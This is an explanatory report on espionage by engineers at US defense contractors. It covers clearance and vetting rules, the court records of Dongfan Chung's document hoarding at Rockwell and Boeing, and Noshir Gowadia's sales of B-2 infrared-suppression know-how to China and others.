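# Espionage by Engineers at US Defense and Aerospace Contractors

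## How US defense contractors hold secrets and how engineers are cleared

Private companies design and build most American weapons, military aircraft and spacecraft. A small number of their engineers have passed technical information to foreign states, some for many years. One was Dongfan Chung, a stress analyst (an engineer who calculates whether a structure will hold under load) who spent most of his career on the space shuttle at Rockwell and later Boeing. Graber (2011), in the appeals court opinion upholding his convictions, *United States v. Chung*, wrote that he was sending engineering course materials to a Chinese professor by 1979. Federal agents first suspected him in 2005, while investigating somebody else. Carney (2009), the trial judge, noted in *United States v. Chung* that Chung held a security clearance from 1973 to 2002. A clearance is a government decision that a person may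 see classified information up to a stated level, so for those decades Chung was part of the system that protects government secrets held by private companies.

### The company's side

A cleared contractor is a company that the government has approved to hold classified information. The Department of Defense Industrial Security Review Committee's *Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Department of Defense Industrial Security Program* (1984) describes how the system worked during the Cold War. The department commissioned it after James Harper was arrested for alleged espionage involving a Silicon Valley contractor. A government office or an already cleared contractor had to sponsor a company and show that it would soon need classified information. The government then investigated the company's managers and checked for foreign ownership or influence. The company signed a security agreement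 that bound it to a long manual of rules on storage, marking and access.

The current rules, in the *Procedures* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, require each contractor to appoint a facility security officer to run its protective measures and a senior manager who stays accountable for them. The security officer works for the company, so a colleague worried about an engineer usually reports first to a fellow employee, though government hotlines also exist. The company must also inspect itself every year, and the government decides how often to send its own reviewers.

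In 1984 the Defense Investigative Service reviewed security at cleared contractor sites. The Department of Defense Industrial Security Review Committee counted fewer than 200 field inspectors for nearly 14,000 sites, or about 70 sites each. Those sites had more than a million cleared employees and some 16 million classified documents. The inspectors also advised the companies they inspected, and the committee wanted to try splitting the two jobs. Its first recommendation was to give more attention to counterintelligence and human reliability, which suggests that inspectors had been concentrating on safes and paperwork.

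### The employee's side

An engineer needs more than a clearance to see a classified document. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) defines an authorized person as someone who has a favorable eligibility decision, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know, meaning that their task requires the information. The government decides eligibility, while people in the workplace judge need to know day by day.

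The Secretary of Defense set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices after a group of Navy men were charged with espionage. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), described need to know as "generally not enforced". It also found that contractors requested clearances that nobody needed, some to keep a stockpile of cleared staff that would help them win classified work, and others to avoid escorting people through restricted areas. These requests crowded out more careful investigation of the people who did handle secrets.

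### Four kinds of material

An engineer at such a company handles information of several kinds, and the rules differ for each.

Classified information is information the government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release would damage national security. The design of nuclear warhead components is one example. Company approval, clearances, locked containers and inspections all exist to protect this material.

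Export-controlled technical data is technical information that nobody may give to foreigners without a license, whether or not it is classified. Boeing's Shuttle Drawing System, a database of space shuttle specifications, held such data. Engineers needed a password and a need to know to get in, and Chung signed an agreement in 2001 confirming that he understood the export restriction. In his defense, the naval engineer Chi Mak emphasized that his documents carried no classified marking. His prosecutors responded in *Government's Notice of Motion and Motion in Limine* (Cardona, Staples and Missakian, 2007) by quoting the regulation that requires a license for unclassified technical data. They also argued that the usual exception for published information does not apply when the destination is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That was the prosecutors' reading, but the regulation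 itself makes clear that classification and export control are separate systems.

A trade secret belongs to the company, which must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because the public does not have it. One Boeing trade secret covered the mechanism that pulls the Delta IV rocket's fueling mast and hoses, more than two tons of equipment, into a shelter in under a second at launch. According to Carney, a large team spent five years and close to $50 million developing it. Boeing locked up the paper copies at night and forbade anyone to take them off the site. It backed its own rules with guards, training and confidentiality agreements, and government inspectors had no part in enforcing them.

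Know-how is the technical knowledge an engineer carries in memory. A stress analyst, for instance, knows how to estimate an airframe's fatigue life, the number of flights it will survive before repeated loading cracks it. A Chinese aircraft factory gave Chung a list of questions about fatigue life in 1985. Export rules cover know-how because they apply to "defense services" (technical help to foreigners) as well as documents, and an engineer's nondisclosure agreements cover what he remembers. However, guards cannot search for know-how, and an engineer can share it in a conversation abroad without any document going missing.

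### The laws, and the five-year window

Prosecutors have had five main offenses to choose from:

- The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes gathering, passing on or unlawfully keeping information that relates to the national defense.
- The Arms Export Control Act punishes the willful export, without a license, of anything on the State Department's munitions list, technical data included.
- The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes, as economic espionage, taking or holding a trade secret while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit (section 1831).
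- The same act punishes ordinary theft of trade secrets for the benefit of anyone other than the owner (section 1832).
- 18 U.S.C. 951 punishes acting in the United States as the agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General.

Under section 951, the prosecution must show that a foreign official directed or controlled the defendant. For economic espionage, the defendant's own intent to benefit the foreign government is enough, as Graber explained, though Carney held that the defendant must also have known that the information was a trade secret. A person who collects published papers for a foreign ministry has not committed economic espionage, even if the accompanying letters show eagerness to help.

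Time limits restrict prosecutors further. Under the general federal rule (18 U.S.C. 3282), they must bring charges within five years of the crime, though Espionage Act offenses carry a longer limit. The grand jury indicted Chung on February 6, 2008, so for every charge the government had to prove a crime committed after February 6, 2003. Much of the most telling evidence was older. Chinese officials had sent him written requests in the 1980s, and the judges could use those letters only to interpret what he did later. Graber found too little evidence that Chung was still conspiring after February 2003 with an official who had last asked him for information in 1988. The court still upheld the conspiracy conviction because of his dealings with Chi Mak.

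Prosecutors can partly avoid the time limit on prosecution by charging possession, which the law treats as a continuing offense. The limitations period starts only when the holder parts with the item. Prosecutors could therefore bring a possession charge over a box of documents taken in the 1990s and still under the house in 2006, but not over one shipped abroad in 1985. An engineer who kept nothing would have been much harder to convict.

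Carney wrote that Chung had been an agent of China for more than thirty years, but no charge required that finding. The verdict in such cases establishes only the last few years of spying, so estimates of how long it went on depend on letters and diaries that the defendant happened to keep.

### What vetting asked, and how often

Most engineers went through only a thin background check. In the mid-1980s a Secret clearance required a personal history form, completed by the applicant, and a national agency check. The Moynihan Commission, which studied government secrecy in the 1990s, described that check as a search of FBI name and fingerprint records, earlier federal investigations of job applicants and, where appropriate, Defense Department files on people already cleared. The check did not require a credit report or a letter to a past employer, and both the 1984 committee and the 1985 commission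 asked the Defense Department to add these. Investigators normally conducted field interviews only for Top Secret clearances. Contractors granted Confidential clearances, the lowest level, to their own staff.

These checks could turn up an arrest or a lie on the form, but an engineer with a steady job, no criminal record and a sincere attachment to another country would keep passing them.

Repeat checks, known as periodic reinvestigations, were rare below Top Secret until the 1990s. The intervals were as follows:

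| Clearance level | Repeat check as of 1985 | Repeat check as of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | every 5 years | every 5 years |
| Secret | none scheduled | every 10 years |
| Confidential | none scheduled | every 15 years |

Under the 1985 rules, a clearance lasted as long as the job required access. An engineer who had received a Secret clearance in 1973, as Chung did, had no recheck scheduled twelve years later. The government then introduced a 15-year recheck interval for Secret clearances. New standards approved in 1997 shortened it to ten years and required repeat checks for Confidential clearances for the first time.

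Reinvestigations were also often overdue. *DOD Personnel* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave the Defense Department's own estimate of 505,786 overdue reinvestigations. That was about one clearance holder in five, and 166,155 of them worked for contractors. GAO distrusted the method behind these figures because each service had counted in its own way and the total left out cases already in the queue, most of which were also overdue. The backlog arose partly because the department had deliberately limited requests for reinvestigation from fiscal year 1996 in order to clear a pile of unfinished ones. People whose checks were overdue normally kept their access, however late the check was. GAO's *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2004) put the backlog for industry staff at roughly 188,000 cases, including more than 61,000 reinvestigations.

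Between checks, the system relied on people to report themselves and each other. Carney wrote that Chung, as a clearance holder, had to disclose any foreign travel and any contact with foreign officials. But the 1984 committee was still recommending that contractor employees report all foreign travel, and the 1985 commission recommended it again. A narrower duty may have existed earlier, but an engineer who flew to China in the summer of 1985 without reporting it did not necessarily break a clear rule.

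### Five explanations for late detection

Several features of this system could explain why an engineer went unnoticed for decades. All of them could have contributed, but they call for different remedies.

1. Investigators examined the person, at long intervals, and did not examine how he handled documents. A records check cannot find binders in a crawl space. If this was the main failure, checking people more often in the same way would have achieved little, and watching what they copied and downloaded would have achieved more.

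2. Collecting looked like ordinary work. Engineers print, copy and file for a living, and Chung's supervisor testified that "guys would take some stuff home" to finish an assignment. The 1984 committee even had a word, "bootlegging", for the improper removal of classified papers, and wanted departing employees to certify that they had none. If this is right, monitoring would produce a great many alerts about innocent people.

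3. Much of the material was unclassified. Government inspectors came to check classified holdings, and a drawing that was merely export-controlled or proprietary lay outside their job. The clearance system could have worked perfectly and still missed its theft.

4. Colleagues trusted long-serving staff and did not report them. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices found that few signs of trouble surfaced once a person had a clearance, and that people often broke security rules without anyone filing a report. That fits misplaced trust. It also fits an office where there was nothing odd to see, and only evidence about what co-workers had noticed can separate the two.

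5. Spies are too rare for routine checks to find. The commission put the cleared industrial workforce at 1.2 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 120 of them were spying, which is one in ten thousand. A check that wrongly flagged one honest employee in a hundred would then throw up about 12,000 false leads, against 120 real ones at the very most.

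## Court record: Dongfan Chung at Rockwell and Boeing

Dongfan Chung's case is a good test of those five explanations because he kept his letters and journals for decades and federal agents found them. He also waived a jury trial, so Judge Carney decided the case alone and issued written findings of fact in 2009, where a jury would have given only a verdict. Two years later, Graber and two other appeals judges reviewed the same evidence and upheld every conviction, though they accepted less of the story than Carney had.

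### A career in stress analysis

Chung was ten when his family fled mainland China for Taiwan during the civil war, according to *The PLA's Unlikely Wingman* (Binder and Northrop, 2020). He moved to the United States in the 1960s, joined Boeing in 1964 and became a citizen in 1972. At Boeing he analyzed stresses in the airframe and rotor hub of the Chinook helicopter. He left in 1969 for McDonnell Douglas, where he worked on the wings of the DC-10 airliner and the F-15 fighter. In 1972 he returned to Boeing for a program to keep B-52 bombers flying longer.

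In the fall of 1973 he moved to Rockwell in Downey, California, and received the Secret clearance that he held until 2002. He stayed for 26 years, mostly on the space shuttle's forward fuselage, the section that holds the crew cabin. Boeing bought Rockwell's space division in 1996 and moved his group to Huntington Beach in 1999. He had a reputation as an innovator, according to the Associated Press article *1st economic espionage trial set in Calif* (2009). Neither judge mentioned a complaint about him from any employer before 2006.

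### Requests from China, 1979 to 1988

The oldest dated item is a letter Chung wrote in 1979 to Ku Chen Lung, a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology in northern China. Chung had sent him graduate engineering course materials, a book and some magazine articles. He wrote that he regretted having contributed nothing to China so far and wanted to help with the Four Modernizations, a government program to improve the military and other industries. Ku thanked him for the time he had spent copying and reorganizing old notes.

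Prosecutors treated 1979 as the start of the spying. The Department of Justice, in *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009), announced that people in the Chinese aviation industry had begun sending Chung "tasking" letters that year. But Graber found no sign that Chung and Ku stayed in touch, and no evidence that Chung had agreed to send him anything that was not publicly available. Ku, by then a US citizen, told the FBI that he did not remember Chung, and later wrote to the trial court that the materials had already appeared in print. The 1979 letter strongly suggests that Chung wanted to help China, but it is poor evidence that he had already given away anything protected.

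By 1985 the requests were more specific. Chen Qinan, a project manager at the China National Aero Technology Import/Export Corporation, a state aviation company, arranged for Chung to come to China for a "technical exchange". Chen asked about the fatigue life and structure of aircraft and armed helicopters. Chung also offered information about the space shuttle, although he acknowledged in correspondence before the trip that it was "classified as secret" and that the Defense Department controlled the helicopter data. He prepared talks of one to two hours each on subjects including the forward fuselage and the shuttle's heat protection.

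He traveled that summer with his family. From Beijing he went to Nanchang, where an aircraft factory gave him a tasking list, a written list of the information a foreign body wants someone to collect. It had more than 45 questions, including how American engineers calculate fatigue life and what US military specifications require. He answered some there and mailed the other answers to a factory engineer named Feng after returning home.

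Chung also told Feng that he had collected a set of books, and that the education consul at the Chinese consulate in San Francisco would arrange their delivery. In another letter he referred to 27 manuals he had sent. The attached list included 24 from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division, and B-1 manuals carried a notice restricting them to Rockwell and selected federal agencies. This is the best-documented transfer of restricted material in the case. Chung worked on the shuttle, and neither judge explained how he obtained the B-1 manuals.

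Chung's next correspondent was Gu Weihao, a senior official in China's aviation ministry. Gu visited him in Los Angeles and wrote in March 1986 that he hoped Chung would often advise him on damage tolerance, which is how much cracking a structure can survive. In a letter of May 2, 1987, Gu asked for help with a 150-seat airliner and with the shuttle, particularly on quality control. He offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou, where they could talk in a small and "very safe" setting. As cover, he suggested that Chung say he was visiting relatives, or that an art academy invite Chung's wife, an artist, so that he could accompany her.

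Gu also proposed that Chung send information through the naval engineer Chi Mak, saying that channel was safer than the others. In April 1988 Gu wrote again, dropped the limits they had earlier set on subject matter, and repeated that Mak was the faster and safer route. By December he was complaining that Chung had not answered his letters. Chung eventually apologized for not writing for more than a year but did not mention the requests.

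### From 1989 to the talks of 2001

Most of the evidence from the next twelve years is of social contact. Gu retired in 1992. Chung hosted him in 1990, 1991 and 1992, and recorded airport pickups, restaurants and sights in his journal. He also dined with Chinese consuls, met an aviation ministry official named Bu Shi Lin, and occasionally saw Chi Mak. Graber pointed out that the surviving letters between Chung and Gu from after 1988 contain only personal news. Chung wrote to Gu again in 1996, 1997, 2001 and 2003, but the contents of those letters are unknown.

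Carney described a disclosure duty that covered even an innocent dinner with a consul. Neither judge recorded whether Chung disclosed any of these contacts. If he had, the reports might not have stood out, because Rockwell received a Chinese delegation in 1990. Agents later found a shuttle presentation for that delegation in Chung's home. It lacked the sensitive details that filled his other briefings, so he had an example of what a Chinese audience could safely see.

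In April 2001 Chung flew to China after spending weeks preparing slides. He gave a talk introducing the space shuttle at Peking University and another in a large classroom at Shanghai University. Carney concluded that Chung had passed on proprietary information there, because the briefings in his home contained it. Graber wrote only that Chung gave presentations on the shuttle. No one produced a recording or a witness from the audience, so Carney's conclusion is an inference, though a reasonable one.

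Money seems to have played little part. Neither judge mentioned a payment to Chung beyond Gu's offer to cover travel costs, and the rewards that Carney listed were medals, pins and an invitation to National Day celebrations in 2002. Investigators would probably have learned nothing about Chung from the credit reports that reviewers in the 1980s wanted in every background check.

### Layoff and return

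Boeing moved parts of its shuttle work to Houston in 2002. Chung declined to go, and Boeing laid him off that September. Between learning that he would lose his job and leaving for China on September 25, he printed heavily from Boeing's Shuttle Drawing System. His home contained more than 700 documents from the database, about 600 of which carried a date and time. Of the dated documents, 514, or 86 percent, were printed during that period. Even if he printed all the undated ones at other times, the share would still be close to three quarters.

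Chung used correction fluid to cover the user name, the time stamp or other details on more than a third of the downloaded documents. On one, he covered a warning that the document was proprietary. An engineer gathering reference material for himself has no obvious reason to do that. Chung's journal for the trip mentions only sightseeing.

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, Boeing brought Chung back as a contractor to help evaluate the accident. His clearance had ended in 2002, but he regained access to the drawing system because its contents were export-controlled and Boeing decided who had a password. He downloaded more specifications between September and November 2003. The government's vetting of clearance holders did not apply to him during his last three years at the company.

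Chung built an index at home. He started a file in January 2003, sorted specifications on 21 occasions early that year, and noted on March 27 that he had put everything in numerical order. He created a second file the next day. He last modified both files on December 15 and flew to China on December 27.

### How agents reached Chung

The investigation took eleven months from the first lead to the house search, and each step depended on paper that somebody had kept.

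1. In October 2005 agents searched Chi Mak's home and found Chung's contact details in several address books. They knew that Mak was passing naval technology to China and suspected that the friendship was more than social.
2. On April 24, 2006, agents interviewed Chung as part of the Mak case. He said that he had met Mak in 1992 through a "Mr. Gu", whom he described as an exchange scholar. His own journals, which the agents had not yet seen, had him meeting Mak in 1990.
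3. In June 2006 agents searched Mak's home again. This time they found Gu Weihao's letter of 1987, as well as a list of requests for aviation technology that Mak, a naval engineer, had no access to.
4. Between August 4 and September 1, 2006, agents went through Chung's trash five times. Each time they found technical documents between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers, more than 1,000 pages in all.
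5. On September 11, 2006, agents interviewed Chung again and searched his house with his consent. They found about 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents, some 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house, along with the letters and journals.

Agents found the 1987 letter from Gu to Chung in Mak's house, where it had apparently been for most of two decades. Without it, they would have had only a few address book entries and an acquaintance that Chung had already explained. They would probably have searched Chung's house much later, if at all.

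The interview in April 2006 gave Chung more than four months' warning. His journals show that he was already discarding papers. He recorded getting rid of old newspapers 27 times between November 2004 and August 2006, and Carney believed that he had begun quietly disposing of papers around the time of the layoff. At his rate of 1,000 pages every four weeks, clearing the house would have taken another 23 years.

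Boeing cooperated with the investigation but did not start it, and neither did a colleague or a clearance review. The detection lag, meaning the time from the first documented disloyal act to the start of an investigation of that person, is about 20 years if counted from the restricted material of 1985 to the address books of October 2005. Counting from the course materials of 1979 gives 26 years, but the 20-year figure is better supported.

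Other accounts give longer spans. *Why did it take so long to catch spy for China?*, in the Christian Science Monitor, gives 27 years. *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, gives more than three decades. Carney wrote "over thirty years" in his introduction and "nearly three decades" in a footnote. The longer figures count up to the search, the trial or the end of his employment, and they depend on treating the 1979 correspondence as espionage.

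### Boeing's controls and what happened

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Armed guards checked identification at the entrance | Chung had valid identification and showed it every day |
| Boeing reserved the right to search employees' bags and cars | Neither judge mentioned a search of Chung's |
| The drawing system required a password and a need to know | Chung had access, and printed more than 500 documents before he left |
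| Engineers had to lock up the Delta IV fueling-mast papers at night and keep them on site | Agents found two of these documents in Chung's house |
| Boeing stamped sensitive papers as proprietary | Most of the papers in Chung's house had the stamp |
| Employees took security training and signed confidentiality agreements | Chung signed several |

Most of these measures keep outsiders out or remind insiders of their duties. Only a bag search could have caught an employee carrying paper to his car, and only if a guard chose to look and knew which papers an engineer could properly take home. The two Delta IV documents are the hardest to explain, because they described a launch-pad mechanism, far from Chung's work on the shuttle's fuselage, and Boeing required managers to approve access. Neither judge said how he obtained them.

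No one knows how the documents left the plant either. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Chung carried them home inside his newspaper. According to both judges, however, he used newspapers when he was throwing documents away.

Carney nonetheless found that Boeing's measures were more than reasonable. For the papers to count as trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect them, and Boeing's own staff testified about the controls. Before the trial, defense filings had hinted that the company had protected the information too little, the Associated Press reported. The trial did not require anyone to determine why the controls failed to stop Chung.

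Chung's supervisor, William Novak, testified at trial that engineers took documents home, although the rules forbade it, and that they meant to return them within days. Several other engineers said they could take documents home temporarily but could not keep them. Neither judge mentioned a sign-out log. Without one, a supervisor who saw an engineer leave with a binder would have had no way to tell whether it came back.

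In 1999 the shuttle group moved from Downey to a smaller building. Novak told his engineers to sort their papers into those they needed in Huntington Beach, those to send to the storage company Iron Mountain, and those to put in the disposal bins. Chung sent him a memo saying he had fourteen boxes ready for Iron Mountain. The judges did not say whether the boxes arrived there. With the whole department packing, a man loading boxes into a car would have attracted little notice, but there is no direct evidence that Chung did this.

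Chung told the agents that Novak had let him keep documents that would otherwise have been destroyed. He told one agent that this happened in 2001, two years after the move. Carney wrote that Novak never gave such permission. But Novak had said only that he did not recall giving it, and Graber agreed with the defense that this did not squarely contradict Chung. She still upheld the false-statement conviction, because Boeing had a general rule against keeping papers at home and had disposed of the old ones carefully.

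### Forty-one pages a day

Chung worked at Rockwell and Boeing from the fall of 1973 to September 2002, about 29 years, or 7,250 working days at 250 a year. Spread evenly over those days, 300,000 pages is about 41 pages a day. Printed on one side only, 41 pages make a stack roughly four millimeters thick, which would fit in any briefcase and look like ordinary work taken home.

Accounts differ on the total. Prosecutors gave a lower figure than the judges, and before the trial the Associated Press reported a still lower one from the government's trial briefs. The Los Angeles Times article *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage* reported 300,000 documents where the court had counted pages, which would make the collection many times larger.

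| Pages found | Where the figure comes from | Pages per working day, 1973 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 225,000 | Trial briefs | 31 |
| More than 250,000 | Justice Department announcements | 34 |
| About 300,000 | Both court opinions | 41 |

Which total is used makes little difference to the daily average. The assumption that Chung took documents at a steady rate matters far more, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The printouts from the drawing system are the only large group with known dates, and he made most of them in a short period before he left in 2002. He could also have taken many documents at once during the 1999 move. A standard storage box holds around 2,500 sheets, so the entire collection would have filled about 120 boxes. If he took 40 boxes in 1999, they would account for a third of it.

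Some of the paper may also be older than his time at Rockwell. Agents found documents on the Chinook, the F-15 and the B-52, all of which he had worked on before the fall of 1973. He may have kept them from those jobs, or he may equally have collected them later, since Boeing owned all three programs after it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Neither judge settled the point. Chung had also sent some material to China and had been throwing pages away for years, so the count from his house in 2006 covers only what remained.

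Whether Chung removed documents daily or in a few large batches matters for deciding what would have caught him. A guard searching bags would have had thousands of chances to stop daily removals, but each time would have seen only a few dozen pages of an engineer's own work. Large batches would have given the guard only a handful of chances, but with much more to see. The heavy printing in 2002 was different because the database could have logged it. A rule that flagged any departing employee who printed hundreds of specifications would have identified him, even if nobody knew of a link to China. It would not have caught the 1985 manuals, which were on paper.

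### What prosecutors proved and what judges inferred

Prosecutors based the economic espionage charges on six documents from the 300,000 pages. The indictment had contained eight such charges, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Former Boeing Engineer Charged with Economic Espionage* (2008). Shortly before the trial, prosecutors asked to drop the two about the C-17 military transport plane.

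Four of the six documents concerned a new phased array antenna for the shuttle, a flat antenna set into the vehicle's skin. Boeing needed stress analysts to work out whether the forward fuselage could bear the load, so these papers were close to Chung's own job. Two of them listed the tasks and hours that the work would require. The other two were slide presentations, much of which resembled what Boeing's engineers had shown at a NASA conference that competitors attended. The trade secret in the presentations was the number of elements in the antenna. NASA never installed the antenna on the shuttle. The remaining two documents described the Delta IV fueling mast, and on appeal Chung did not dispute that they contained trade secrets.

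The six convictions were for possessing these documents with the intent to benefit China. Neither judge cited evidence that any of the six documents had reached China, but Carney stated more broadly that Chung had sent his information by mail, by sea freight and through other people. Graber, when discussing the length of the sentence, wrote that he had given Chinese officials nonpublic information on the Delta IV, the F-15 and other programs, though her summary of the evidence describes no delivery of Delta IV information.

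The evidence about Chung's December 2003 trip to China has the same gap. He had spent the year downloading and indexing, and he updated his index less than two weeks before he flew, but there is no direct evidence of what he did in China or whether he handed anything over. Graber reasoned that a judge could believe Chung had done such tedious work because someone in China wanted it. That inference about his motive is plausible, but the agents found no written request from those years.

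The list of aviation requests found in Mak's home might have filled the gap. Its author expressed an "urgent need" for manufacturing standards for fighter planes, including the F-15, and asked for Boeing's technical information on chemical milling, a way of thinning metal parts with corrosive liquid. Carney thought the list was clearly meant for Chung, but it had no name on it and was in an envelope to Mak from his sister. Graber accepted it as evidence because Chung had access to the technologies on the list and kept documents that matched it, but conceded that the missing name might weaken it.

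The two opinions differ most on the conspiracy charge. Carney named nine people as Chung's co-conspirators, including the Harbin professor and the consuls he dined with. Graber accepted one of them, Chi Mak, for the period after February 2003. She considered the consular dinners sporadic social contact and the 1985 B-1 delivery a response to a one-time request. She based her finding about Mak on Gu's old letters, the downloads of 2002 and 2003, and a shuttle document on which Chung had written Mak's name and telephone numbers in Chinese.

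When an appeals court reviews the evidence behind a conviction, it asks whether any rational judge or jury could have reached the verdict, reading the evidence in the way most favorable to the prosecution. It does not retry the case. Graber's court found that the evidence met this standard on every count, which does not mean it agreed that everything happened as Carney described it.

The damage is also uncertain. At the sentencing, the judge said he did not know exactly what Chung had passed to China, though he was sure it had hurt Boeing and national security. John Pike, who directed the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told the Christian Science Monitor he could not detect any Chinese military advance beyond what he would have expected. That is weak evidence that the harm was small, because an outsider could easily miss a better fatigue calculation inside a Chinese aircraft factory.

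### The defense and the sentence

Chung's lawyer, Thomas Bienert, called his client a pack rat. He showed the judge photographs of a house with papers on every surface, stacked on the floor and overflowing the bathtub, as the Associated Press reported in *First Economic Espionage Trial Begins In US*. Chung said he had taken the documents home to write a book. Carney called the pack-rat explanation "ludicrous" because a hoarder does not catalog his papers, pass some on and selectively destroy others. Graber noted that the only evidence of a planned book was Chung's own word.

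Bienert had a better argument about the letters. According to the Deseret News article *Economic espionage trial winds down*, he told the court that Chung may have shared public information more than 20 years earlier but balked when his contacts wanted more. As proof, he pointed to Gu Weihao's complaints about Chung's long silence. The correspondence partly fits this account. Chung stopped answering, his eventual apology contained no technical information, and there is no dated request to him after 1988. But the account does not fit 1985, when he offered shuttle material he had described as secret and sent manuals Rockwell had restricted. It also does not explain the correction fluid or the shuttle index.

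Chung could have been both a hoarder and a spy. His collection covered nearly every program he had ever worked on, which suggests he never threw anything away, and he may have drawn on it when somebody in China asked. In that case, he gave China far less than the 300,000 pages he kept. The definite evidence that he helped China comes from the mid-1980s and from 2001 to 2003, with more than a decade of dinners and sightseeing in between. If he was inactive as a spy during that gap, investigators would have had very little to notice, however good their methods.

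His lawyers also argued at sentencing that he had held no government-classified information. Graber did not dispute this, but replied that the sentencing rule covered any nonpublic information related to national defense, whether or not the government had classified it and even if it belonged to a contractor. If the lawyers were right, inspecting classified papers would not have uncovered his collection.

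Chung asked for leniency at his sentencing in February 2010, telling the court, "I'm not a spy. I'm only an ordinary man" (*Engineer gets 15 1/2 years for giving secrets to Chinese*, Boulder Weekly). The judge sentenced him to 188 months in prison. Boeing set up a company-wide insider threat program in 2014, which Security Magazine linked to the wish to prevent another case like his (*Mitigating the Insider Threat*). Chung died of Covid-19 in a federal prison in North Carolina in May 2020, aged 84.

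## Court record: Noshir Gowadia, the former B-2 engineer

Noshir Gowadia helped to design the B-2, an American bomber that is hard to detect with radar or heat sensors. He left Northrop, the company that made it, in the 1980s, at least sixteen years before the earliest disclosure that prosecutors proved. The jury found that China paid him to design a new part for one of its cruise missiles, and that he gave classified facts about the B-2 to people in Switzerland, Israel and Germany. A typical headline about him, tportal's *Američki B-2 bombarder učinio je nevidljivim, a onda tajnu prodao Kini* (Croatian for "he made the American B-2 bomber invisible, then sold the secret to China"), simplifies these findings. Chung's case rested on a house full of documents, and Gowadia kept documents too, but he mainly sold China his help as a designer.

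### Northrop, Los Alamos and a firm of his own

Gowadia worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and had Top Secret access, according to *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case* by Kidwell, historian of the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, which took part in the case. In *United States v. Noshir Gowadia* (2014), the appeals court opinion upholding his convictions, McKeown called him a lead engineer of the system that suppressed the B-2's infrared signature, the heat radiation that sensors can use to detect an aircraft.

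He continued doing classified work for another decade. According to the Department of Justice's January 2011 press release, *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*, he worked as a government contractor until 1997, when his security clearance ended. Kidwell also places him at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. tportal, retelling a Popular Mechanics article, reported that he lost the clearance after a dispute over a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If so, officials had some reason to think he was aggrieved, but the claim is second-hand.

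Kidwell dates the founding of Gowadia's consulting firm, N.S. Gowadia, Inc., to 1999, but McKeown wrote that he started it shortly after leaving Northrop. The difference matters because by 1999 he was outside the clearance system, whereas in earlier years the government could still have asked him about any customers he was seeking. The date he left Northrop is also uncertain. A trial witness testified that he signed a debriefing form on leaving in June 1984, two years before the date the Justice Department gives.

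### Why exhaust gives an aircraft away

A jet engine emits a lot of infrared radiation, both from the hot metal inside the tailpipe and from the exhaust gas. Heat-seeking missiles steer toward this radiation. At the trial, Colonel Roger Vincent, an F-15 pilot, testified that the American AIM-9 missile locks onto a heat source and that he had trained to use it against cruise missiles.

The lock-on range is the distance at which the missile can do this. A sensor twice as far away receives a quarter of the radiation, so if the air absorbed nothing, cutting the signal to a quarter would halve the lock-on range, and the attacker would have to fly much closer before firing. The nozzle is the shaped outlet at the back of the engine. A low-signature nozzle reduces the signal, typically by hiding hot metal from view or mixing the exhaust with cooler air.

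None of this is secret, but how well a particular design works, and therefore how close a particular missile must come, is sensitive. Both halves of the case were about that kind of information.

### What he sold, and to whom

Gowadia's firm offered the Advanced Infrared Suppression System (AIRSS), which was meant to suppress the infrared signatures of other aircraft as his earlier system had done for the B-2. In October 2002 he wrote to an official at the Swiss Ministry of Defense, described his success with the B-2 and offered to do similar work on Swiss military helicopters. He sent comparable proposals to businesspeople in Israel and Germany about a commercial aircraft. The Swiss proposal contained Top Secret information, and the others contained information classified up to that level. Kidwell describes the Swiss disclosure as top secret information about a Eurocopter helicopter, but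 according to the charges, the secrets concerned an American defense system, and the helicopter was the aircraft he hoped to work on.

His work for China began at about the same time. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips there at the Chinese government's expense, often entering and leaving without a visa or a passport stamp, and he used email accounts under false names. He designed an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile, helped with tests and analyzed the results. The jury convicted him of two specific transfers of classified information to China:

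- a slide presentation on the nozzle, with an assessment of how well a redesigned version worked;
- a computer file that predicted the heat signature of a Chinese missile with his nozzle fitted, and how the missile would fare against an American air-to-air missile.

The second would have told the Chinese engineers roughly what the nozzle was worth in combat.

China paid him at least $110,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Kidwell's figure of about $2 million covers the missile work and other secrets about the B-2's propulsion, and the court papers do not support it. His other customers may have paid him more than China did. An FBI agent's affidavit described more than $250,000 in wire transfers from Switzerland and Australia in 2002 alone, before the first of the six trips. The Taipei Times reported that he had a $15,000-a-month mortgage on a house overlooking the ocean on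 Maui, so the Chinese money would have covered about seven months of payments.

He also hid his earnings. He controlled three foreign entities, including a Liechtenstein charity supposedly for children, and admitted at trial that he had never used that entity to give anything to charity.

### The verdict and the sentence

After a 41-day trial and six days of deliberation, a jury in Honolulu convicted Gowadia on 14 of 17 counts on August 9, 2010. The government had dropped four other counts before trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015) lists each count.

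| Charge | Counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiring to export, and exporting, defense services and technical data to China without a license | 1, 2 | Guilty |
| Disclosing defense information in a talk and its slides, dated July 31, 2003 | 3, 4 | Not guilty |
| Giving China defense information to aid a foreign nation | 6, 8 | Guilty |
| The same offense, for an emailed analysis of airflow | 7 | Not guilty |
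| Disclosing defense information to people in Switzerland, Israel and Germany | 9 to 11 | Guilty |
| Exporting technical data to the same three countries without a license | 12 to 14 | Guilty |
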